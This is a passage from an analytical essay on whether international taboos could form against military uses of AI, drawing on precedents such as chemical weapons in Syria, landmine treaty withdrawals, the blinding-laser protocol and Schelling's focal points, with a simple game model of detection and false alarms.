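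Assad's successors have treated the weapons as a disgrace to get rid of. In February 2025 they received an OPCW delegation that included the first member of the organisation's investigation team to enter Syria (OPCW, 2026). On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. The decision had 66 co-sponsors, the most for any draft decision in the organisation's history (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). In August, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*). In November, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

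Syria's new government risks little by condemning the man it overthrew, and it badly wants to restore relations with the West. But giving up chemical weapons would not help a country regain its respectability if other governments no longer cared about them. Most governments seem to believe in the prohibition about as firmly as they did before the Syrian war, but the war damaged the expectation that anyone who broke it would face serious consequences.

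### Landmines on Russia's border

The states that left the landmine ban broke no rule. They gave notice, as the treaty allows, and explained themselves in public.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the 1997 treaty, which bans making, keeping and using anti-personnel mines. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their armies needed the freedom to use any weapon that might help defend NATO's eastern flank. Finland announced on 1 April that it would leave too. Withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice, so the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. About 160 countries remained in the treaty.

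Russia never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and has laid mines on an enormous scale in Ukraine. Its neighbours had accepted a ban that their likely enemy had not, which seemed tolerable while an invasion looked remote. Those that left still promised to obey the laws of war and protect civilians, and Estonia's defence minister said his country had no plans to make, stockpile or use the mines. For Estonia, at least, leaving was mainly a way to send Moscow a signal and keep its options open.

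The treaty does not let a country at war complete a withdrawal until the war ends. Ukraine, a member at war, notified the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several other members objected.

The stigma against landmines held up poorly under threat. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. A parliament that regarded landmines as taboo would not have debated their usefulness and then approved them by such a margin. The stigma may never have been strong in Finland or Poland, since Finland stayed out of the treaty until 2012 because of its long border with Russia, and Poland ratified it only that year. Their earlier compliance was mostly a sign that they felt safe.

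Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said he regretted Finland's decision and warned that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma around mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them. Norway had helped to create the treaty, so its government had more reason to stay. It also has a much shorter border with Russia, and it's impossible to tell from one country which mattered more.

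### Which of these pressures would act on AI

The threat of retaliation in kind can prevent a first breach, but carrying it out after a breach spreads the practice. At sea, each side answered the other's violations with more violations. Outsiders punished Syria's use of gas with missiles, sanctions and the loss of its vote, rather than with gas, so the punishment did not normalise chemical attacks.

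Autonomous killing looks much more like the submarine case. An army facing drones that choose their own targets will want similar drones, especially if its own are too slow because they wait for a human decision. A country has less reason to copy an enemy that has let a machine control its nuclear launches, because automating its own missiles would not stop the enemy from attacking by mistake. Reciprocity between enemies hardly matters for AI help with weapons of mass destruction, because nobody answers a terrorist's pathogen by making another one, though competition between AI companies could have a similar effect.

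The sinking of the *Athenia* shows that an accident can threaten a red line. Scharre and Lamberth give another example from the same war. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation. That restraint ended after German bombers hit central London by mistake one night and Britain bombed Germany in return. Autonomous weapons will sometimes kill the wrong people. If Legro is right, an army that already wants more freedom will treat such an accident as a reason to drop the rule, while one that dislikes the weapon will try to contain the damage. Commanders could also blame the software, sometimes correctly, which would be a better excuse than a false entry in a war diary. With nuclear launch, the first accident could start a nuclear war, and there might be no later chance to repair the norm.

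Denial helps a norm survive because the offender concedes that the act would be wrong. But it helps much less when nobody can prove the offender is lying. Investigators of chemical attacks in Syria had victims, witnesses and chemical traces. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a missile with AI may look identical to one without it, and that a government could change the software after inspectors leave. A nuclear state could therefore hand more of the launch decision to a machine while continuing to praise human control, and other states might still believe the norm was intact.

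Third-party punishment is most plausible for AI help with chemical or biological weapons. Almost every government already condemns those weapons, and an AI company is far easier to punish than a state because courts can fine it and customers can leave. A nuclear-armed state that automated its launch decisions would be much harder to punish. Russia, for example, could use its Security Council veto to shut down an inquiry into crimes committed by an ally or by Russia itself.

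A norm against autonomous killing would come under the most pressure if the threats countries face changed. The countries that gave up the landmine ban are much smaller than Russia, and weapons that need fewer soldiers would appeal to them for similar reasons. Support for a ban from governments that do not expect to fight soon is therefore weak evidence that the ban would hold. The landmine treaty at least required members to give six months' notice before leaving, which gave other governments time to object and prepare. An unwritten norm against an AI use would have no notice period, so other countries might not learn that a government had abandoned it until the weapon appeared in battle.

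## Can a weapon be stigmatised before it has been used?

The stigmas against gas and nuclear weapons took hold after people had seen what those weapons did to their victims. Most proposed red lines on AI would require governments to give something up before there are any victims. States have occasionally done this. The best-known case is the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers. But the conditions that made that ban possible are missing for some uses of AI.

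### How states came to ban blinding lasers

A laser beam can silently burn the retina from a long way off. Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, and in 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a few states that were interested in the weapons objected. There was little discussion, because most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. They had heard about plans to put lasers in space, but not about laser rifles.

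The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At the third, experts compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last, officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding, but most people there favoured a new treaty. Elsewhere the ICRC met more basic resistance from many officials, who readily accepted that the law protects civilians but struggled with the idea that it limits what an army may do to enemy soldiers during a battle.

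The opportunity to regulate laser weapons came when public anger about landmines led governments to agree to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Sweden pressed them to leave room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

That spring Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. It wrote in its sales leaflet that one of the device's main uses was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck recalls that this news seemed discouraging but helped, because ministries that had thought the weapons were decades away stopped being indifferent.

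In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser programmes. The same month, the ICRC publicly declared blinding illegal as a method of warfare. Carnahan, in *Unnecessary Suffering, The Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, notes that the ICRC had never denounced a specific method of warfare in this way. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 1 September, three weeks before the review conference opened in Vienna, the Pentagon prohibited lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. In October it cancelled the Army's laser, soon after awarding the first production contract for what Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, describes as an expected $250 million programme. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

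Low military value probably made the ban on blinding lasers possible, but embarrassment over publicity seems to have determined its timing. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, explained the United States' change of mind by saying that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. In the White House's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997), President Clinton told the Senate that American forces did not need the weapons. This lack of need, the realist explanation, does not seem enough on its own, because the Army had wanted its laser enough to sign a contract, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone discovered in the summer of 1995 that it worked badly. The publicity, however, had changed. Some commanders had also been uneasy for years. The Army sent prototypes to the 1991 Gulf War but never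 used them, and in Somalia in January 1995 General Anthony Zinni forbade his troops to dazzle people with lasers.

### What the ban leaves legal

The protocol forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, or to transfer them to anyone. Unenhanced vision means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. The French delegation had taken "specifically" to mean "exclusively", so the ICRC pressed the negotiators to make this explicit. Blindness counts as permanent if it is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling, and the protocol equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what a normally sighted person sees at 200.

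This leaves a great deal legal:

- States may still build and stockpile blinding lasers. Ten delegations wanted to forbid production, but four objected that this would require verification.
- They may use lasers that dazzle temporarily, as American forces later did in Iraq.
- They may use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind people by accident, as long as they take feasible precautions.
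- They may aim lasers at optical equipment. Campaigners called this a loophole, because a beam pointed at a pair of binoculars passes straight through to the eye. Doswald-Beck replies that such blinding would be deliberate, so the exemption for "incidental or collateral" effects cannot cover it.
- They may use a laser to kill, a result that Crootof calls "morally bizarre".

The protocol also contains no procedure for dealing with suspected violations. The State Department recommended it to the Senate partly because it confirmed that other battlefield lasers were legitimate.

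Crootof reported in 2015 that no state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict. But no government is known to have badly wanted to break the ban, so this record is little evidence of how strong the stigma is. A version of the weapon also existed before the ban was adopted in 1995. British warships carried a laser "dazzle sight" in the early 1980s, which Doswald-Beck counts as the only blinding laser that anyone had deployed.

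### Outrage without victims

Campaigners against an existing weapon can draw on *normative shock*, the public outrage that follows when people see what it does. Shock gets attention, makes delay look callous and forces the weapon's defenders to justify it. Campaigners against a future weapon have no victims to point to yet. In 1899 the American delegate at The Hague, Alfred Thayer Mahan, opposed the ban on gas shells because nobody could yet prove that they were cruel.

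The usual way to stigmatise an unused weapon is to link it to something that already shocks people. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 … Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed First World War soldiers blinded by gas. Price, the historian of the gas taboo, calls this technique grafting. It requires a real resemblance between the new weapon and the old one, and an audience willing to be shocked. Many Europeans thought bombing from the air was dishonourable, but that did little to stop their governments from bombing rebels in the colonies.

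The ban on explosive bullets shows that an early law can later be extended to a new weapon. Russia had developed a bullet for blowing up ammunition wagons, and by 1867 a new version would also explode inside a human body. Russia offered to give it up if others did, and in 1868 nineteen European states agreed at St Petersburg not to use such bullets against one another. Britain had insisted on limiting the ban to wars between these states so that it could use the bullets in colonial wars. In the 1890s it began making the dum-dum bullet, which expands in the body instead of exploding, and argued that the ban did not apply. Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that efforts to remove ambiguity from a rule can make it harder to apply to new technology, and exact wording makes arguments like Britain's possible. But the other governments at The Hague in 1899 thought the two bullets were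 similar enough and banned the dum-dum as well. Britain accepted the ban by 1907 because defending the bullet was hurting its reputation.

Early law on bombing was much less successful. After the balloon ban lapsed, states agreed in 1907 not to bombard undefended towns "by whatever means". In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules against terrorising civilians from the air. Governments never adopted them, but the League of Nations still cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. States did not agree on detailed rules for air attacks until 1977, long after Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima had burned. The failed efforts arguably prepared the way for the 1977 treaty, but if every failed ban can be counted as groundwork for a later one, no outcome could be evidence against early bans.

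A failed attempt can also backfire. In 1988 a U.S. government *Memorandum of Law* cited the failure of Sweden's proposals as an acknowledgement that using lasers against people was legal, on the grounds that no new rule would be needed if it were already illegal.

The best moment for a ban may therefore be quite brief. The philosopher David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control before people know enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and that by the time they do, control is slow and expensive. *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, suggests aiming for a "viability window", when a battle-ready weapon is clearly about to appear but nobody has used it yet, as was the case for lasers once Norinco's leaflet appeared.

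### Are lasers a good precedent for AI?

In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* urged governments to treat the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Crootof answered that autonomous weapons have little in common with blinding lasers and are more like crossbows and submarines. States knew exactly what they were giving up with blinding lasers, and they had dazzlers as a substitute. Autonomous weapons can do things that no other weapon can, and armies were already using some of these weapons.

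Human Rights Watch acknowledged that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but it concluded that this made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. That urgency is a reason to want a ban, but it does not show that one is likely. The organisation has a better answer to the worry about dual-use technology. In 1995 several governments feared that a ban on blinding lasers would interfere with useful ones, but it did not. Armies still guide weapons with lasers, and surgeons use them to correct eyesight.

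Another reply, from the ICRC post, is that the laser case offers a useful lesson in timing even if the weapons are nothing alike. In 2019 it was reasonable to hope that autonomous weapons could be stigmatised before they were used. Ukraine has since fielded crude autonomous drones against Russia, so for some autonomous weapons it is probably too late.

The ban on blinding lasers is a much better precedent for a ban on AI control of nuclear launch. Few governments seem to want AI to have that control, human officers already do the job, and a narrow ban could leave other military computing unrestricted, much as the laser protocol still allowed rangefinders. AI help with nerve agents or pathogens may be even easier to stigmatise in advance, because campaigners can tie the new prohibition directly to the old ones against poison and disease.

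### Why governments wait

If early bans are sometimes possible, it is puzzling that there are so few. Justin Key Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, blames secrecy. He makes the argument in *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019), a working paper he revised in 2026. His 2026 article on the same question takes its title, *The Opacity Trap*, from his name for the problem.

In Canfil's theory, a state that leads in a new technology keeps its work secret so that rivals can't copy it. Rivals keep their work secret too, so the leader can't tell how far behind they are. As long as it believes its lead is safe, it has little reason to bargain the technology away. By the time it learns that others are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already deployed, and the leader is in a race it cannot win. Canfil therefore expects early control to appeal only to unusually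 farsighted states that suspect their lead will be short. He tests the theory on weather weapons, on systems for launching weapons from the deep sea, and on a dataset of anticipatory agreements since 1850.

The laser case fits this rather well. Norinco advertised its weapon to find buyers instead of keeping it secret, so the United States learned about a competitor before either army had come to depend on blinding lasers. The ICRC's experts had already warned in 1991 that rich countries would keep their monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most. Britain had made a similar calculation about aircraft. It refused to ratify the balloon ban of 1899 but supported renewing it in 1907, by which time it feared that air power would threaten its navy.

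AI development is not entirely opaque. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that states like to keep their options open early on, but thinks people often overstate such obstacles to agreement. Armies absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would still cover capabilities that are changing years later. And because companies develop much of AI commercially, some of their standards and testing practices are already public. This helps with AI models that anyone can buy, but much less with software inside a nuclear command system, where the obstacles seem as great as ever.

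### Does an AI red line need a disaster first?

*Warning shots*, a 2026 essay, argues that governments could act on AI before a system kills a lot of people, because public concern has grown very fast this year without such a disaster, and because job losses could also create the political will. Many people who worry about AI assume that governments will do nothing until that happens, and some even hope for a small disaster, or "warning shot", to prompt them to act.

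There are precedents for acting early besides lasers. The newsletter The Option Space points out that states negotiated the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties before any major disaster, but adds that domestic competition, security rivalry and polarised politics might make this harder for AI. A demonstration of what a technology can do may be enough to prompt governments to act. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* counts about one regulatory event per month after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, compared with 0.15 per month before it. But press coverage of AI was unusually favourable at the time, and regulating a product people like is a long way from making it taboo.

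Waiting for a disaster also assumes that a small one will come before a large one. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* argues that today's warning signs are about as strong as any we will get before the first catastrophe. And people may draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay against hoping for such events, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that many Americans responded to COVID-19 by turning against vaccines.

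A disaster can also make a weapon look useful, as gas did to the British after the attack at Ypres. The bombing of Guernica caused outrage in 1937, but within a few years Britain and the United States were bombing cities on a far larger scale. Hiroshima eventually helped to create the nuclear taboo, but it also showed every government that the bomb worked, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

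Whether a disaster stigmatises a weapon depends largely on whether it looks like a failure. If an autonomous weapon shot its own side's troops, generals would have a reason to distrust it. If a swarm of them destroyed an armoured brigade in an hour and killed the people of a nearby village, the public might be appalled while armed forces around the world ordered the same weapon. A pathogen made with AI help would turn governments and companies against giving such help, but it would also show terrorists that the method works. For nuclear launch, the most useful shock would be a near miss in which a machine recommended an attack because of a false alarm and an officer refused, since this would clearly be a failure. It could help to create a stigma only if the government concerned admitted that it had happened.

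## Where can a clear line be drawn through a technology that comes in degrees?

Anyone who wants to stigmatise a use of AI, before or after a disaster, has to say exactly which use is off limits. This was fairly easy with gas and nuclear weapons. An army has either released gas or it hasn't, and a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. AI has no such obvious boundary, because software can take over a decision little by little.

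### Why "no gas" was easier to agree on than "some gas"

Enemies often share an interest in limiting a war but can rarely negotiate the limits, so each has to guess which limit the other will respect. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) compares them to two parachutists who land apart and have to find each other. If one of them happened to say on the plane that he would head for the highest hill, both will go there, even if the other hates climbing. They choose the hill because it stands out, a quality called salience, though it may be neither the best nor the fairest meeting place.

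Schelling argues that a tacit limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives, because enemies who cannot talk will not converge on a point along a scale. In the Second World War, for example, the two sides could have settled on gas against soldiers only, gas for the defender only, or no gas without warning. Some of these rules might have been more sensible than a complete ban. But "some gas" raises questions that "no gas" does not, about how much, where and in what circumstances, and neither side could count on the other to answer them the same way.

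People will go out of their way to stay within such a limit. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb air bases in China, and the unspoken rule was that Chinese bombing raids had to start from North Korea. Schelling recalls in his Nobel lecture that Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets.

By the late 1950s engineers could make very small nuclear weapons, and some planners argued that these were just another form of artillery. Schelling accepted that the physical difference had mostly disappeared, but argued that because nuclear weapons now came in nearly every size, no particular size was a natural place to stop. The only limit that was obvious without being stated was "no size, on any target". He proposed asking several people to write down, separately, a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, with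 a prize if all their answers matched. He predicted that anyone who wrote something complicated would match few others or none. He admitted that the exercise would not prove that a limit could hold in a war.

Breaking a limit of this kind is open and dramatic, and it leaves both sides unsure whether they will find another limit in time. People who valued the nuclear boundary therefore defended it even where crossing it looked harmless. The neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation and does less damage to buildings, did not go into production under President Carter, partly because critics feared that its milder effects would tempt armies to use it. A proposal in the 1970s was to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously dismiss the idea without argument.

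### Do people care about the means or the damage?

The type of weapon seems to affect how people respond to an attack, even when the death toll is similar. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider showed each of nearly 1,100 Americans from an online labour market a description of an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, lists nine versions of an attack on a power plant, combining three means (cyberattack, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons) with three effects (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). According to the pair's summary for the politics site Good Authority, when the attack killed thousands, 42 per cent supported airstrikes in return if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear.

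So the means mattered even when the death toll was the same. Farrell and Glaser (2017) had made a similar argument in *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine*. If people see cyberattacks as different in kind from physical attacks, then answering a cyberattack with bombs may look like escalation, even if the bombs do no more harm.

But the survey supports Schelling less than it first appears to. The boundary he cared about most was between nuclear and conventional attacks, and the gap there was only seven points. Kreps and Schneider also suggest that people may have doubted whether anyone could identify a cyberattacker, or been unable to imagine a cyberattack killing thousands, and neither explanation involves a feeling that someone has crossed a line. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of support for retaliation, calls the reason unclear.

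The newer, digital means made people more lenient, which is awkward for norms against AI uses. A killing in which software chose the victim might likewise shock the public less than an ordinary one, particularly if it looked like a malfunction.

### Degrees, civilian uses and invisibility

Three features of AI weaken different parts of Schelling's argument. People who doubt that AI could become taboo often treat these features as one when they call the technology too diffuse to ban.

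Because AI comes in degrees, it is hard to say where a ban on it would begin. Bombs also come in degrees, but their scale has a clear zero, which Schelling could use as the line. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that "No AI" is less clear than a ban on gas because people disagree about what counts as AI. Autonomy is also hard to define. Simmons-Elder, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that critics complain the American definition of lethal autonomous weapons is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which militaries have had for generations.

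AI's civilian uses make it harder to give up completely. An army could manage without poison gas, but Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states renouncing industrialisation. Civilian use also makes a technology feel ordinary. Schelling suggested in 1960 that a government wishing to erode the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons might use "nuclear dynamite" to move earth in poor countries. AI became ordinary without any such plan, through everyday uses like writing emails. Still, states can outlaw a military use and leave the civilian ones alone, as they did with blinding lasers.

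AI is also invisible from outside, which weakens mutual recognition. Schelling's limits hold because each side can see the other keeping them and knows that its own breach would be just as visible. Even a sharp line can fail this condition. During the Cold War, a missile either carried a nuclear warhead or didn't, but the difference was hard to verify, so several treaties limited whole classes of missile instead. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. That would restore a visible boundary, but it would also ban many weapons that nobody had objected to.

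The same features come up repeatedly in comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The concerns in these works include that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is intangible, and that outsiders would struggle to verify any agreement. The works also mention differences that have little to do with where to draw a line. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology early on. AI also advances faster, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

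Hatz thinks comparing AI with nuclear technology is still worthwhile, partly because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. Many of the works propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control uranium, because chips are physical and countable. This might slow the spread of powerful systems, but it does not help anyone decide which uses are shameful.

Most of the differences Hatz lists concern AI as a whole, and the review left out works that argue for extending existing agreements to particular applications such as AI weapons. A taboo would only have to cover one application. The nuclear taboo never covered all nuclear technology either. Countries that would be appalled by a nuclear attack run reactors and treat cancer with radiation. Comparing one use of nuclear technology with one use of AI greatly weakens the objection that AI is general-purpose, but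 it doesn't weaken the objection about invisibility.

### One drone strike, with less and less human choice

Suppose a small drone carrying explosives destroys an army truck on a road near the front and kills the driver. In each version below, the attack and its result are the same, but the human operator has a smaller role than in the one before. A witness at the roadside could not tell the versions apart, so imagine an outsider who can examine the software, the recordings and everything the operator saw. Could this person say that someone had crossed a line?

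1. **The operator picks the truck on a video screen and steers the drone into it.** This is remote control, and the machine has decided nothing.
2. **The operator picks the truck, and software steers the last few hundred metres in case jamming cuts the radio link.** A person still chose the target. Heat-seeking missiles also steer themselves, so few people would see a line here.
3. **Software marks five vehicles on the screen, and the operator picks one.** The operator may never notice a sixth vehicle, such as an ambulance, that would have made them hesitate. Software now shapes the choice, but officers have always chosen among targets that somebody else found for them.
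4. **Software proposes the truck, and the operator approves.** With ten minutes and a clear picture, this is a real decision. With three seconds and a blurred picture, after fifty approvals in a row, it is a formality. The outsider can recognise both extremes but cannot say at which second one turned into the other.
5. **Software attacks the truck unless the operator cancels.** This looks more like a line, because silence now counts as consent. Yet an operator with ten minutes to cancel has more control than one with three seconds to approve, so an army could cross this line and end up with more human control than before.
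6. **The operator tells the drone to hit any military truck on a stretch of road in the next hour, then loses contact with it.** No person chose this truck. That makes the drone an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, and the outsider finally has something definite to point to. But if the stretch is a hundred metres long and the operator knows that it holds one truck, they have chosen it in all but name. If the drone may search a whole province for a month, they have chosen very little.
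7. **Software at headquarters decides which roads to attack and sends the drones.** No person takes part in the strike. Almost anyone would say that the army had crossed a line by now, though the general who switched the system on could reply that this was the human decision.

The most promising place for a line is the point where no person has chosen the particular target. This is a difference in kind, and it can be stated in one sentence. But the size of the area a drone searches and the length of its search vary by degree, so an army accused of crossing the line can argue that its operator knew roughly what the drone would find.

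Real weapons also move up and down this list. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that loitering munitions, which wait over an area and then crash into a target, can shift between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks depending on the mission. They consider labels such as "human-in-the-loop" too vague to describe what these systems do. They propose stricter oversight of any system that needs machine learning to function and uses it to help decide on force, even if it only gives advice. This is appealing as regulation because it would catch dangerous software before anyone relied on it, but it is much too wide to be the boundary of a taboo. Hardly anyone will feel revulsion at software that draws a box around a truck, which the proposal would include.

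The gradual sequence also creates a political problem. In Schelling's account, people who dislike a barrier can dissolve it by crossing it when crossing hardly matters. He cites the suggestion that Dulles and Admiral Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw the siege of Dien Bien Phu in 1954 partly as a chance to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable. Autonomous weapons can gain acceptance without such a plan. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, homes in on radars, and few people feel strongly about destroying one. Every later step then looks like a small extension of something armies already do.

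### Drawing the line around a decision instead

A rule can name a decision that must stay with a person, or an outcome that nobody may cause, without defining AI or measuring its share of the work. Lamberth and Scharre point to the protocol on blinding lasers, which bans laser weapons designed to blind but doesn't limit a laser's power. The best-known rule of this sort for AI is that a human must order any launch of nuclear weapons.

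This rule handles the clearest case well. A machine that detects an attack and fires missiles without an order from anyone breaks the rule, whether it runs on a modern AI model or a few old relays. The rule would probably also pass Schelling's prize test. If people had to write down a limit on AI in nuclear forces without consulting one another, most would write something close to this rule, while their limits on drones would vary widely.

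Its weaknesses show up in less simple cases. A president could sign a peacetime order to launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory and nobody in the capital answers. A human would have ordered that launch, perhaps years before it happened. Better wording could fix this, for example by requiring a person to order each launch after the warning that prompts it. A country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike would object to that requirement, but it would understand what the requirement ruled out.

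A president might have four minutes to decide, a recommendation to fire, and no information except a machine's assessment. If the president agrees, a human has ordered the launch, as the rule requires. But no wording can guarantee that the human thought about it, so AI advice to nuclear commanders could make the rule meaningless without anyone breaking it. As with the fourth drone, approval can gradually become a formality.

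A rule that a human must decide is much less vague for nuclear launches than for drone strikes, because launch decisions are far rarer. A government can reasonably insist on a separate human order for a nuclear launch, which would be a single momentous event. An army at war may carry out hundreds of drone strikes in a day, so its officers will want to give orders that cover many strikes at once. Under such orders, it is very unclear what counts as a human decision.

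### Which candidate has the clearest line?

AI control of nuclear launch has the clearest line of the three. A launch has either happened or not, and the same is true of an order to launch. The only vagueness is in the quality of the decision behind the order.

A ban on making weapons of mass destruction has a clear enough line, but it applies to whoever makes the weapon. An AI company needs a rule about helping them, and help comes in degrees. A chatbot might explain to a student how nerve agents affect the body, which is in textbooks, or describe a common laboratory technique. Working out why someone's batch of sarin failed is plainly over the line. Companies cannot simply leave the dangerous part out, since, as Lamberth and Scharre observe, the ability to assist such attacks is part of what makes these models generally capable. Companies could prohibit helping anyone who is trying to make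 a weapon, but users can lie about what they want.

Autonomous killing has the least clear line. A rule about outcomes, such as one against killing civilians, applies equally to weapons that people aim, so it doesn't single out machines. A rule that a person must choose every target would be clear, but it would prohibit weapons that armies have owned for decades, and those armies would demand exceptions. A narrower rule might let machines select objects but never people. That is at least a difference in kind, and Schelling's parachutists could probably have settled on it without communicating. But the truck in the example had a driver, and an army that wanted to kill drivers could claim to be targeting only trucks.

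The order of the last two depends on whether a complete ban is achievable, because Schelling's advice for a scale with no natural stopping place is to stop at zero. An AI company can come close to zero by refusing nearly everything to do with making nerve agents, though this will annoy some chemists, whereas no army is going to give up every weapon that steers itself. However, "no person chose this target" is a clearer line than any definition of help, which is a reason to reverse them.

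This ranking leaves out whether anyone could detect a breach. Nuclear launch would drop from the top to near the bottom if ranked by detectability, because other countries probably could not see inside a command system. A drone that has been hunting trucks on its own may at least leave wreckage for the other side to examine.

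## Can a norm last when breaches are hard to see or to attribute?

A clear norm does little good if nobody can tell when someone has broken it, and a breach inside a nuclear command system or a drone's software would be hard to see. Even when an attack is visible, attributing it means establishing who carried it out to a standard that others accept, which took investigators years in Syria.

Governments have less reason to keep a norm they can break unnoticed, and those that do keep it may be unable to prove that they have.

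### How much detection does restraint need?

A simple repeated game with invented numbers shows how these two problems interact. Suppose two governments each refrain from some use of AI as long as the other seems to. Each period of restraint is worth L to a government, and a breach brings it an immediate gain of g. The other side detects a breach with probability p and mistakes compliance for a breach with probability q. Either a detected breach or a false alarm ends restraint for good, and neither side gets anything after that. Governments value a benefit next period at δ times the same benefit now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

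Call the total value of complying V. A compliant government gets L now and, with probability 1 − q, escapes a false alarm and faces the same prospects next period. So V = L + δ(1 − q)V, which gives V = L / (1 − δ(1 − q)). A single breach adds g but cuts the chance that restraint survives from 1 − q to 1 − p, at an expected cost of δ(p − q)V. Restraint holds if the gain is no larger than this cost:

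g ≤ δ(p − q)L / (1 − δ(1 − q))

If δ = 0.9, L = 1 and g = 3, a breach is worth three periods of restraint. With no false alarms, the other side needs to detect only about 33 per cent of breaches. If compliance sets off a false alarm one time in ten, it needs to detect about 73 per cent, because a government that expects to be blamed anyway has less to lose by cheating. With these numbers, each extra percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate by four points. Once false alarms happen more than one time in six, restraint fails even if the other side detects every breach.

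A more sensitive detector can therefore make things worse. An intelligence agency that catches 70 per cent of breaches but raises a false alarm one time in ten is just short of reliable enough to sustain restraint. A more cautious agency that waits for solid proof would be reliable enough, even if it caught only 40 per cent of breaches, provided it never accused anyone wrongly. Attribution matters too, because an alarm deters only if it identifies the culprit. If outsiders notice 80 per cent of breaches but can attribute only 40 per cent of those, the effective detection rate is 32 per cent, which is slightly too low even without false alarms.

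The game assumes that one alarm ends restraint for good, which rarely happens in real life. Most states went on shunning gas after Assad used it. The assumption is more realistic in wartime. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Governments that forgave more would lose less from false alarms, but they would also deter cheating less.

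If a use of AI leaves no trace, p is zero, and restraint holds only if a government gains nothing from the breach. The same is true if p equals q, because the accusers are then only guessing.

Disgust can make up for poor detection because it lowers g. It restrains a leader who finds an act abhorrent even if nobody else would ever learn of it. A leader like Nixon, who on Tannenwald's account was held back by other people's convictions, lacks that restraint. So a norm against an invisible use of AI can last only if the few people in a position to break it hold it as a real taboo or don't want what it forbids. Most governments don't want AI to control nuclear launch, but one that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might.

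### The Kargu-2 in Libya

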